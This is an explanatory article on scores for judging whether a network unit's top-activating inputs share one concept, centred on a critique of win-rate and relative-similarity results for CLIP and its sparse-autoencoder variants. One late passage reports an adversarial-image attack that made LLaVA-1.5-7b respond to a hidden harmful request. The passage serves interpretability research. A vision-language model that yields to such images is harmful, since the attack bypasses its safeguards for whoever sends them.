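# Win-rate and similarity scores for testing whether a neuron's top-activating inputs share a concept

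## What top-activating inputs are and why their likeness is measured

The top-activating inputs of a unit in a neural network are the inputs in a dataset that produce the unit's highest values. A unit here is any single number that the network computes on its way from input to output, such as the output of one neuron or of one channel in an image network. Its value for a given input is called its activation. To learn what a unit detects, researchers run a dataset through the network, sort the inputs by activation and look at the first ten or twenty, called the top set. If every picture in the top set shows a parrot, the obvious guess is that the unit detects parrots. Several scores now replace this inspection with a calculation of how alike a unit's top inputs are. They compare the inputs in the top set with one another, usually against a baseline sample of random inputs.

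*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares two such units from work on CLIP, an OpenAI network that relates images to text. One is a neuron in CLIP itself, and the images that activate it most strongly range from cellphones to rulers. The other belongs to an add-on network that the researchers trained on one of CLIP's layers, and its top-activating images all show parrots. The parrot unit is monosemantic, meaning it responds to one concept, while the CLIP neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated ones. Coherence is the degree to which the inputs in a set share one concept.

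Cellphones and rulers are both flat and rectangular, so one could argue that the neuron has a single concept. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) addressed a similar objection about a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The researchers generated images from scratch to increase the neuron's activation. These showed cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle shape common to them all. Language models have such neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

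The usual explanation for why training produces polysemantic neurons is superposition. A layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept gets its own combination of neurons and the combinations overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as most concepts are absent from most inputs. Bricken and colleagues add another cause, which they illustrate with a model of one neuron. Suppose each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A to D, and each feature determines what comes next in the text. If the neuron fires only on A, the model has to guess among three continuations for every other input, and the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower.

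A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for pulling the concepts apart again. It takes the vector $\mathbf{x}$ of a layer's activations and rewrites it as a sum,

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i ,$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset, each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a fixed direction and each $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is zero or positive. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises large values of $f_i$, so that only a few differ from zero for any one input. The $f_i$ are the SAE's latents. Each latent is a unit with a top set of its own. Bricken and colleagues rewrote 512 neurons as 4,096 latents, one of which responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) in the training text, but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. When the team searched the top twenty examples of the original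 neurons for Arabic, they found one neuron, with one Arabic example. To show that latents in general are more coherent than neurons, though, one needs a way to measure coherence over thousands of units.

That takes numbers in place of pictures or sentences. An embedding model, a separate pretrained network, supplies them: it turns each input into a vector, and inputs with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors,

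$$s(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|} ,$$

and runs from -1 to 1. The simplest coherence score is the average similarity over all pairs in the top set. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed this as an "Interpretability Index", with a unit's top five images and therefore ten pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that two images of the same thing have similarity 0.8 and two images of different things 0.2. Five parrots then score 0.8. Three cellphones and two rulers make four matching pairs and six mismatched ones, which gives (4 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.44. Whether 0.44 is low depends on what five random images from the same dataset would score, which is the reason for a baseline sample.

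Other scores test whether likeness can separate inputs that activate a unit from inputs that don't. The results are usually summarized by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating input scores higher than a randomly chosen non-activating one. If two activating inputs score 0.9 and 0.6, and two non-activating inputs score 0.7 and 0.2, the activating input scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

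### Word intrusion

Scoring a set by its coherence is older than the work on neurons and comes from topic models, programs that extract themes from a collection of documents. A topic is a probability distribution over words, and people interpret it by its most probable words, much as they interpret a unit by its top inputs. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested a topic's coherence by taking its five most probable words, adding an intruder, shuffling the six and asking people to pick the word that didn't belong. Most people spot "apple" at once among dog, cat, horse, pig and cow, but they can only guess with car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire. The intruder had to be improbable in the topic but probable in another, so that nobody could pick it out merely for being rare.

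The score, which they called model precision, is the fraction of people who find the true intruder. If $\omega$ is the intruder and $i_s$ is the word that person $s$ picks, out of $S$ people, then

$$\text{MP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}[\,i_s = \omega\,] .$$

Eight workers did each job. One topic, from a model of *New York Times* articles, consisted of committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis, and 87.5% of the workers chose "taxis", a word that the model had put there. The test also showed, as existing measures had not, that a model could fit the data well without producing coherent topics. Of the three kinds of topic model that Chang and colleagues compared, the one that generally predicted unseen documents best did worst with the human judges.

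Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, applied the test to word embeddings, the vectors that programs use to represent words. Each dimension is a unit that assigns a number to every word, and the words with the highest numbers form its top set. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on two standard collections of 300-dimensional vectors, GloVe and word2vec, and got 1,000 latents from each. For 300 randomly chosen latents per collection, they showed workers the four strongest words and one intruder, and took the majority answer of three workers. The workers' precision rose from 22.97% on the original dimensions to 68.35% on the latents for GloVe, and from 26.08% to 74.83% for word2vec. Guessing among five words succeeds 20% of the time, so the original dimensions did hardly better than chance. Similar words do lie close together in the original vectors, but the individual dimensions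 don't stand for anything a person can recognise.

### Why researchers wanted automatic scores

Human judges are slow, and Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014) noted in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves* that needing them rules out word intrusion on a large scale. They automated the test with statistics on which words occur together. They also tested a direct measure, the average pairwise similarity of a topic's top words, which resembles the scores for neurons. Over whole topic models, both worked well. The automatic intruder test correlated with the human one at above 0.9 in most cases where the statistics came from the same kind of text as the topics, and the similarity measure correlated with it at 0.907 and 0.925 on the two document collections. On single topics, the automatic intruder test's correlation was only about 0.6, while two halves of the human panel agreed with each other at about 0.75.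 Averaging hides errors on individual topics, and those errors matter to a researcher studying one particular unit. Subramanian and colleagues used an automatic coherence metric from this work to tune their autoencoder before the workers judged it.

The number of neurons to examine has grown since. OpenAI's 2023 project on explaining neurons covered all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). At a minute per neuron, a person would need about 5,100 hours to look at them. Sampling helps if the aim is to estimate an average for the whole network. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) collected human judgments on 80 neurons of the image network DINOv2, and random subsets of 30 gave averages that typically fell within about 0.014 of the full set's 0.556. But the 80 are themselves a sample from a much larger population, and sampling leaves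 the neurons outside the sample unjudged.

Another way to avoid relying on human judges is to have a language model describe the unit in words and then test the description. In the OpenAI project, GPT-4 wrote an explanation from five top-activating excerpts, then used only that explanation to predict activations on other text. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Only about 1,000 neurons reached 0.8. The rest may have had no single concept, or GPT-4 may have failed to describe it. The score can't distinguish between these possibilities, which is Paulo and Belrose's main complaint in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025). They also doubt that an interpretable unit must have a meaning that fits in a sentence, since a person may recognise new cases of a pattern without being able to state it.

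Explanation-based scores are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the explanation and the phrasing of the explanation. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the SAE architecture did on all four metrics they tried. For the prediction test on the small language model Pythia-160M, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the architecture for less than 7%. Scores that don't use an explanation avoid the noise from the explanation-writing model and the phrasing, but they still depend on the corpus and the draw of examples, which were the larger sources of noise in most of the tests.

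In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) say they use only embeddings because human annotation is costly and language-model judges have limited reliability. Their win rate and relative similarity score require only the top-activating inputs, a random sample and an embedding model.

### The argument in four steps

People rarely care about the likeness of a few images for its own sake. They want to conclude that a unit detects a certain concept and that the network makes use of it. Getting there from a top set takes four steps:

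1. The top inputs are alike.
2. The likeness does not come from the dataset, the embedding model or the baseline sample.
3. The top inputs represent the rest of the unit's activity.
4. The unit reflects something that the network learned and uses.

A coherence score measures step 1 directly. Steps 2, 3 and 4 can each fail even when the score is high, so they need separate evidence.

The classic failure at step 2 is neuron 221 in the last layer of the language model BERT, described in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). In a set of Quora questions, the neuron's top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each top set was coherent but suggested a different concept. Two annotators then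 looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sets had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top sets from neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences, but also in 82% of the top sets from random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of neurons. The paper attributes this partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors: similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset fills its own region, so the far end of almost any direction holds a cluster of related sentences.

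The measurement method can also make inputs seem alike. An embedding model that weights backgrounds heavily would rate unrelated animals on grass as similar. A baseline sample of unusually varied images would make almost any set of top-activating images look alike by comparison.

Step 3 matters because the top set is a tiny part of what a unit does. Bricken and colleagues sorted the tokens that activated their Arabic latent by activation strength. Above an activation of 5, 98% of the tokens were Arabic, but where the latent was barely active, only 25% were. A top set drawn from the strongest activations would therefore look nearly perfect. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that a test that uses only highly activating inputs gives the same result whatever the other inputs contain. Paulo and Belrose also found that judges have more trouble spotting an intruder among weakly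 activating examples.

As for step 4, the random directions in BERT show that a top set can be coherent even if training did not single out the unit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that sparse autoencoders, among other methods, can yield plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random weights. An SAE learns from activations alone, so a latent could capture structure in the data that the network does not use. Bricken and colleagues tested whether the model used the Arabic latent by setting it to zero in the middle of a computation, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

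Olah and colleagues required still more evidence before they called a family of units in InceptionV1 curve detectors. Top-activating images from a dataset were one of their seven arguments. They also fed the units artificial curves, rotated real images until one unit stopped firing and the next one started, traced which later units take the curve detectors as input, and built a replacement circuit with hand-set weights that behaved much like the original. They still left open the possibility that some other, rare stimulus might activate the units.

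## Win rate and relative similarity, as applied to CLIP

CLIP has one part that turns an image into a vector and another that turns text into a vector of the same length. Training moves the vectors of a picture and its caption closer together and moves those of mismatched pairs apart. The CLIP model that Yan and colleagues studied produces vectors of 1,024 numbers, and each of the 1,024 positions is a unit. Both images and captions activate the units, so each unit has a top set of images and a top set of captions. Yan and colleagues wanted to know which units specialise in images and which in text, and they needed a coherence score that would work for both.

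*The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proposed two scores in February 2025, the relative similarity score (EmbSim) and the similarity win rate (WinRate). A revised version, retitled *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, came out in July 2026. It has the same formulas but different results for two of the four models.

### Calculating the scores

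For one unit, and for either images or captions, the calculation has four steps:

1. Find the $m$ inputs with the highest activations. Yan and colleagues use $m = 20$.
2. Pass them through an embedding model and stack the resulting vectors as the rows of a matrix $Z_+$.
3. Do the same with $m$ random inputs to get $Z_-$.
4. Compute $S_+ = Z_+Z_+^\top$ and $S_- = Z_-Z_-^\top$.

The entry $(S_+)_{ij}$ is the similarity between top inputs $i$ and $j$, and $(S_-)_{ij}$ is the similarity between random inputs $i$ and $j$. (These are cosine similarities if every vector has length 1, a step that the formulas leave out.) The two scores are

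$$\text{EmbSim} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(\frac{(S_+)_{ij}}{(S_-)_{ij}}-1\right), \qquad \text{WinRate} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}\big[(S_+)_{ij}>(S_-)_{ij}\big].$$

The condition $i<j$ counts each pair once and leaves out the comparison of each input with itself. With 20 inputs, there are 190 pairs. EmbSim measures how much more similar the top pairs are than random pairs, as a proportion of the random pairs' similarity, while WinRate only counts how often the top pairs are more similar. A model's score is the average over its units.

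The two can rank units in opposite orders. Here is an invented example with three inputs and therefore three pairs:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | EmbSim | WinRate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | | |
| Top inputs of unit A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Top inputs of unit B | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

Unit A has one very similar pair and loses the other two comparisons. Unit B wins all three by a little.

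For images, Yan and colleagues used the embedding model ViT-B-16-224-in21k, a Google network trained to sort pictures into thousands of categories. For captions, they used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small network trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. Similarities from the two models lie on different scales, so they added a binary score, WinRate. An excess of 0.05 over the similarity of random pairs is a 10% increase if that similarity is 0.5, but a 50% increase if it is 0.1. This difference in scale may affect CLIP's results. Its EmbSim of 0.11 on images and 0.45 on captions would suggest that its units are far more coherent on text, but its WinRate is 0.65 on images and 0.59 on captions.

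The appendix mentions that CLIP's own encoders could replace the two embedding models, which would probably change the scores a good deal. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) compared three image encoders on the MonoSemanticity score, a relative of EmbSim that weights pairs by activation. CLIP consistently gave the highest scores, followed by BLIP2 and then DINOv3. The paper attributes inflated scores to encoders whose vectors point in a narrow range of directions, so that almost any two inputs look alike. Comparing with random inputs corrects for some of this, but it can also make EmbSim too low for these encoders. If top pairs score 0.8 and random pairs 0.7 in such an encoder, the excess is 14%, while scores of 0.2 and 0.1 in an encoder with more spread-out vectors give an excess of 100%.

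### Results for four models

Yan and colleagues scored plain CLIP and three alternatives:

- DeCLIP is a variant of CLIP that learns from image–image and text–text pairs as well as from images with captions.
- CLIP+NCL adds a small network on top of CLIP and trains it to match images with captions, under the constraint that its outputs can't be negative. NCL stands for non-negative contrastive learning, and the constraint tends to leave few outputs active at once.
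- CLIP+SAE adds a sparse autoencoder that keeps the 32 largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.

The team trained both add-ons on about 2.9 million captioned web images from Conceptual Captions. Each cell in the table below gives the February 2025 figure, then the July 2026 figure.

| Model | EmbSim, images | EmbSim, captions | WinRate, images | WinRate, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
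| CLIP | 0.113 → 0.11 | 0.451 → 0.45 | 0.652 → 0.65 | 0.594 → 0.59 |
| DeCLIP | 0.058 → 0.06 | -0.073 → -0.07 | 0.615 → 0.61 | 0.457 → 0.46 |
| CLIP+NCL | 0.161 → 0.14 | 0.592 → 0.45 | 0.727 → 0.71 | 0.608 → 0.60 |
| CLIP+SAE | 0.120 → 0.17 | 0.244 → 0.74 | 0.667 → 0.60 | 0.540 → 0.61 |

In the February 2025 figures, CLIP+NCL led in all four columns. The SAE scored higher than plain CLIP on images and lower on captions, by both measures. In the later figures, the SAE leads in every column except WinRate on images, where CLIP+NCL still leads. The SAE's EmbSim on captions has tripled, while its WinRate on images has dropped from slightly above plain CLIP's to below it.

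Yan and colleagues don't explain the change. The CLIP and DeCLIP rows are the same apart from rounding, so the data and the embedding models probably stayed the same and the team retrained the two add-ons. If so, retraining alone was enough to change which method came out best. Plots in the appendix show both scores changing during training, so the stopping point may matter too.

Some details in the appendix make the comparison harder to interpret. The SAE has only 1,024 latents for CLIP's 1,024 units, which leaves little room to separate overlapping concepts. Researchers usually use many more latents than units. The SAE's average also excludes latents that never became active. The code printed for CLIP+NCL ends in a linear layer, which can output negative numbers, but the formula in the February 2025 paper ends by setting negative values to zero. The appendix also names both ViT-B-32 and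 ResNet50, which are separate OpenAI CLIP models, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose between them. Vectors of 1,024 numbers fit ResNet50.

### Where the two scores disagree

In the July 2026 figures for images, the SAE scores higher than CLIP on EmbSim (0.17 against 0.11) but lower on WinRate (0.60 against 0.65). Both scores use the same latents and top images.

This result could arise if many latents resemble unit A above, with a few near-identical images among otherwise unrelated ones. It could also arise if the latents differ from one another. Suppose that a fifth of them have very coherent top images, with an EmbSim of 0.85 and a WinRate of 1, and that the rest score no better than random images, with an EmbSim of 0 and a WinRate of 0.5. The averages are then exactly 0.17 and 0.60. CLIP's averages could come from a thousand units that are all slightly more coherent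 than chance. A researcher looking for units like the parrot latent would prefer the hypothetical SAE, despite its lower win rate. The scores of individual latents could show whether the SAE that Yan and colleagues trained is like this, but the averages can't.

In the main text, the revised paper combines the two scores into one by averaging them:

| Model | Images | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.380 | 0.520 |
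| DeCLIP | 0.335 | 0.195 |
| CLIP+NCL | 0.425 | 0.525 |
| CLIP+SAE | 0.385 | 0.675 |

Yan and colleagues conclude from this that the SAE and NCL have the highest monosemanticity on both images and captions. But the SAE leads CLIP on images by only 0.005, because it scores 0.06 higher in EmbSim and 0.05 lower in WinRate. These scores have only two decimals, so rounding alone could account for the lead. NCL's lead over CLIP on captions is equally small.

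Averaging also mixes two scales. A unit with no coherence would get about 0 for EmbSim and 0.5 for WinRate, for a combined score of 0.25. EmbSim has no upper limit and can easily dominate the average. It accounts for 0.145 of the SAE's 0.155 lead over CLIP on captions. The team had added WinRate to avoid depending on the scale of the similarities, but averaging it with EmbSim reintroduces that dependence.

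For DeCLIP's captions, the WinRate of 0.46 is below chance and the EmbSim is negative, so both scores indicate that the top captions are slightly less alike than random ones. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that polysemantic units remain common in DeCLIP. But polysemantic units should still score above chance, since even a mix of cellphones and rulers usually has more matching pairs than random pictures do. A result below chance needs another explanation. Perhaps DeCLIP's units respond most strongly to odd captions that resemble nothing else, or perhaps the random captions happened to be unusually similar.

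### From the scores to monosemantic features

Yan and colleagues check whether their scores measure monosemanticity by comparing them with earlier findings that SAEs produce monosemantic features. If the scores are higher for CLIP+SAE than for CLIP, they agree with those findings, which Yan and colleagues treat as evidence that the scores are reliable. With the February 2025 figures, both scores would have failed this test on captions. With the July 2026 figures, both pass on captions, but only one passes on images.

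Even a clear pass would be weak evidence, since adding an SAE changes many things, any of which could raise a score. Relying on it would also rule out using the scores as evidence for SAEs, because the argument already assumes that SAEs work. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) nevertheless uses them that way, citing the study to support the claim that SAEs trained on CLIP have more monosemantic units. It also cites *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, which compares its score with people's choices between pairs of sets of top-activating inputs. Yan and colleagues list the lack of a human study among their limitations.

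The paper's examples suggest where the scores might differ from human judgment. The team picked six units at random, two for each of three groups, and described their top inputs. Unit 667's top images all contain some ocean blue, on otherwise varied objects. Unit 242's top captions share a tone of strong emotion, but one is about a cat tree, another about a sinkhole and a third about showing off one's nails in front of a castle. A person can see what the captions have in common, but a sentence encoder trained on meaning may well place them far apart. An image encoder trained on object categories may do the same with the blue objects. The paper doesn't give the scores of these six units, which would have been an easy way to check.

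#### Modality fidelity

The other part of the argument is a prediction. If some units specialise in images, their top images should be more coherent than those of units that specialise in text, and the reverse should hold for captions. To sort the units, Yan and colleagues fed about 15,000 image–caption pairs to each model and calculated a Modality Dominance Score for every unit $d$:

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|z^{(d)}_{\text{img},i}|}{|z^{(d)}_{\text{img},i}|+|z^{(d)}_{\text{txt},i}|},$$

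where $z^{(d)}_{\text{img},i}$ and $z^{(d)}_{\text{txt},i}$ are the unit's activations for the image and the caption of pair $i$, and $M$ is the number of pairs. The closer $R(d)$ is to 1, the more the images dominate. Units more than one standard deviation above the model's mean count as image-dominant, those more than one below it as text-dominant, and the rest as cross-modal.

Visual fidelity is the coherence of the image-dominant units' top images minus that of the text-dominant units' top images. Textual fidelity is the same difference for captions, with the groups swapped. Both should be positive. The July 2026 values are:

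| Model | Visual, EmbSim | Visual, WinRate | Textual, EmbSim | Textual, WinRate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | -0.007 | -0.007 | -0.017 | -0.069 |
| DeCLIP | 0.009 | 0.005 | -0.001 | -0.059 |
| CLIP+NCL | 0.043 | 0.002 | 0.210 | 0.018 |
| CLIP+SAE | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.146 | 0.016 |

Yan and colleagues rank NCL first and the SAE second. On images, the two scores again give different rankings, with NCL higher on EmbSim and the SAE higher on WinRate. Most of the differences are small, and the paper gives no error bars. NCL's visual fidelity by WinRate is 0.2 percentage points. These figures also changed between versions. In the February 2025 version, CLIP's visual fidelity was -0.118, and the team called the SAE the best model on both images and text.

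For plain CLIP, the prediction fails in all four columns. Yan and colleagues conclude that CLIP's units mix visual and textual information. But the failure could also mean that the sorting is wrong or that the coherence scores miss what the units have in common. If a positive difference is taken as confirmation that the units specialise, and a negative one only as evidence that CLIP is entangled, no result can count against the scores.

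#### Removing and editing units

The team tested the sorting without using coherence. In a larger CLIP model, they set one group of units to zero and trained a simple classifier on the rest. Removing the 426 image-dominant units lowered accuracy on images from 77.6% to 75.0%, while removing 426 random units lowered it to 75.7%. Removing the 554 text-dominant units lowered accuracy on text from 71.3% to 68.3%, compared with 69.3% for random ones. Both groups mattered more than random units, as the sorting would predict, but the difference was a percentage point or less.

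The group sizes are also puzzling, because the stated cut-offs can't leave only 44 of the 1,024 units as cross-modal. To balance 554 units lying more than one standard deviation below the mean, the 426 above the mean would have to lie about 1.2 standard deviations away on average. The standard deviation of the whole set would then be larger than the one used to define the groups. The team must have sorted this model's units in some other way.

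An experiment with adversarial images gave much larger differences. The researchers altered a landscape picture so that its CLIP vector resembled that of a written harmful request, then showed it to LLaVA-1.5-7b, a language model that accepts images. The attack worked 73.26% of the time. They then altered the picture again to bring its vector closer to that of a harmless one, but only in selected units, using the same number from each group:

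| Units brought closer to the harmless image | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 73.26% |
| Image-dominant | 62.71% |
| Random | 54.28% |
| Cross-modal | 35.44% |
| Text-dominant | 24.89% |

The harmful content was written text, so this order is expected if the sorting works. The units came from plain CLIP, where the text-dominant group had less coherent top captions than the image-dominant group. Superposition would explain how both results can hold, since the units in a group could jointly represent the meaning of a text.

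## What a given win rate can show: worked calculations

WinRate estimates the probability that two of a unit's top inputs are more alike than two random inputs. This makes it an AUROC with top pairs as the positive cases and random pairs as the negatives. If the top inputs have nothing special in common, either pair is equally likely to be more alike, so the chance level is 0.5.

The usual way to estimate such a probability is the Mann–Whitney statistic $U$, which compares every value in one group with every value in the other and adds up the wins, counting a tie as half a win. Dividing $U$ by the number of comparisons gives the AUROC. Twenty top inputs form 190 pairs, and so do twenty random inputs, so there are 190 × 190 = 36,100 possible comparisons. WinRate makes only 190 of them, because it compares each top pair only with the random pair in the same position of the matrix.

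That position is arbitrary, since random inputs have no natural order. Unit B in the invented example above has top similarities of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.35, which beat the random similarities of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.30 one by one, so its WinRate is 1. Listing the same three random inputs in a different order can leave the unit with only one win and a score of 0.33. Making all nine comparisons gives 6/9, or 0.67, in any order. The order matters less with 190 pairs, but making all 36,100 comparisons removes the problem and takes a computer almost no time.

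Neither version takes account of the margin by which a pair wins.

### Mixtures of concepts

Suppose that two inputs with the same concept always beat a random pair, and that two inputs with different concepts win half the time. If a fraction $w$ of the top pairs share a concept, then

$$\text{WinRate} = w + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+w).$$

For a top set of 20, this gives:

| Top inputs | Pairs sharing a concept | Other pairs | WinRate |
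|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of one concept | 190 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 19 of one concept, 1 outsider | 171 | 19 | 0.95 |
| 10 each of two concepts | 90 | 100 | 0.74 |
| 10 of one concept, 10 unrelated inputs | 45 | 145 | 0.62 |
| 5 each of four concepts | 40 | 150 | 0.61 |
| 20 unrelated inputs | 0 | 190 | 0.50 |

A unit whose top inputs are split evenly between parrots and rulers would score 0.74, so a score that high doesn't show that they all share one concept. Scores just above 0.6 are even harder to interpret, because a unit with four concepts and a unit with one concept in half of its top inputs get almost the same score.

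A unit with no recognisable concept can get 0.61 too. Suppose that the similarities of random pairs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and that the top pairs have the same spread around a mean of 0.24. The probability that a top pair wins is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.24-0.20}{0.10\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.61,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A mild preference for outdoor scenes might be enough to produce such a difference. CLIP's published average of 0.65 on images has the same ambiguity: it would fit units in which 30% of the top pairs share a concept, or units in which all pairs are a little more alike than chance.

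### From the average to the whole matrix

Averaging the 190 similarities discards information about which inputs are similar to each other. If a researcher sorts the four-concept unit's inputs so that similar ones are next to each other, its similarity matrix has four blocks of high values along the diagonal, while the matrix of the unit with slightly raised similarities has none.

Clustering algorithms do this sorting automatically. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) applied one to the 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer of the image classifier ResNet-50. They took the 100 images that activated each neuron most, cropped them to the part responsible for the activation, and divided the crops into two clusters by their CLIP vectors. Then they subtracted the average distance within clusters from the average distance between them. A large difference suggests that the neuron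 has two separate meanings. The difference was small for most neurons but noticeably larger for a few hundred, including one that responds to both dog faces and horizontal lines of text.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) turns the same idea into a polysemanticity score. It adds up the vectors in each of two clusters and subtracts the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1:

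$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1 - s\Big(\sum_{\mathbf{v}\in V_1}\mathbf{v},\ \sum_{\mathbf{v}\in V_2}\mathbf{v}\Big).$$

$I_{\text{poly}}$ can separate the two units that both had a WinRate of 0.61. Suppose pairs with the same concept have a similarity of 0.8 and other pairs 0.2. The unit with four concepts then has an $I_{\text{poly}}$ of 0.62 if the algorithm puts two concepts in each cluster. The unit whose pairs all have similarities around 0.24 gets about 0.24, provided the clusters don't differ systematically. A unit with a single concept gets 0.02. In user studies with more than 200 participants, the paper's scores for clarity (the average pairwise similarity), polysemanticity and the similarity of two units' concepts each had a correlation above 0.74 with human judgments.

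Real units can also have nearly the same average similarity but different clusters. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) scored several ways of rewriting the activations of the image network DINOv2, using each unit's top 30 images. Average similarity was 62.8% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most, and 62.9% for one type of SAE. But the polysemanticity score was 23.5% for the principal components and 16.5% for the SAE, so the principal components' top images fell into more distinct groups.

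Using exactly two clusters works poorly when a unit has more than two meanings. In the invented example, a unit with two concepts gets an $I_{\text{poly}}$ of 0.76, more than the unit with four. Dreyer and colleagues found a real case in neuron 1177, which apparently has three meanings. Its images were far apart overall, and they were still almost as far apart within each of the two clusters.

Some algorithms find the number of clusters themselves. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) starts with every example in its own cluster and merges clusters up to a distance limit of 0.5. Bağcı and colleagues use HDBSCAN, which groups densely packed points and leaves out doubtful ones. The neurons in their published examples have between one and eight clusters. These methods still have settings that affect the result, so a researcher should check that the clusters persist when the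 settings change.

### Sampling error

An average over 190 pairs is based on only 20 top inputs. Each input belongs to 19 pairs, so replacing one changes a tenth of the comparisons. The comparisons are therefore not independent. If they were, a unit at chance level would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/190}$, or 0.036.

Every comparison has an input in common with 36 others. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two comparisons that share an input, the variance at chance level becomes

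$$\frac{0.25}{190}\,(1+36\rho).$$

A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard error to 0.078, as if there were about 41 independent pairs. A score of 0.61 is then 1.4 standard errors above chance. About 8% of units with no coherence would score that high by luck, or roughly 80 in a layer of 1,024 such units. The standard significance test for the Mann–Whitney statistic assumes independent values, so it would overstate the significance of such scores.

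A better test is to draw many random sets of 20 inputs and score each as if it were a top set. The share of random sets that score at least as high as the unit's top set estimates how often chance would produce such a score. For an error bar, a researcher can resample whole inputs, along with all their pairs, instead of individual pairs.

#### The random draw

The formula of Yan and colleagues uses a single draw of $m$ random inputs as its baseline, which adds another error. Suppose the pairs in this draw average 0.22, while random pairs in the whole dataset average 0.20, with the same standard deviation of 0.10 as before. The chance level then falls from 0.50 to 0.44. If every unit uses the same draw, averaging over a thousand units doesn't remove the error, because all their win rates are shifted in the same direction. A new draw for each unit would let the errors cancel out. A larger baseline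 is better still, since 1,000 random inputs supply 499,500 pairs and the baseline can be calculated once for all units.

#### The size of the top set

For a fixed mixture of concepts, $m$ hardly affects the WinRate. A top set split evenly between two concepts has a WinRate of 0.74 with 20 inputs and 0.75 with 100. But a larger top set includes inputs that activate the unit less strongly, and these may belong to other concepts. If a unit responds strongly to parrots and less strongly to rulers, its top 20 inputs might all be parrots, giving a WinRate of 1, while its top 100 contain 60 parrots and 40 rulers, giving a WinRate of 0.76.

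A very sparse latent has the opposite problem. If it is active on only 12 inputs in the dataset, a top set of 20 must include 8 on which it is inactive. Even if the 12 share a concept perfectly, the WinRate is only 0.67. Researchers can avoid this by leaving out inputs with zero activation and stating how many remain.

Repeating the calculation for several values of $m$ shows both problems. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), which uses an AI model to judge the top images, includes such a check with 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50 images.

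#### The average over units

As with the SAE trained on CLIP, telling whether a few units are very coherent or all of them are slightly coherent requires a plot of the individual units, not just the layer's average. Dreyer and colleagues plotted each neuron's overall distance against the separation of its clusters, which distinguished neurons with two distinct meanings from neurons whose images were only varied.

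### The denominator in EmbSim

EmbSim does take account of the margin, but it divides by the similarity of each random pair, which can be close to zero or negative. For a top pair with a similarity of 0.30, the result depends heavily on the random pair it happens to meet:

| Random pair | Calculation | Term in EmbSim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | (0.30 - 0.10) / 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.01 | (0.30 - 0.01) / 0.01 | 29 |
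| -0.05 | (0.30 + 0.05) / -0.05 | -7 |

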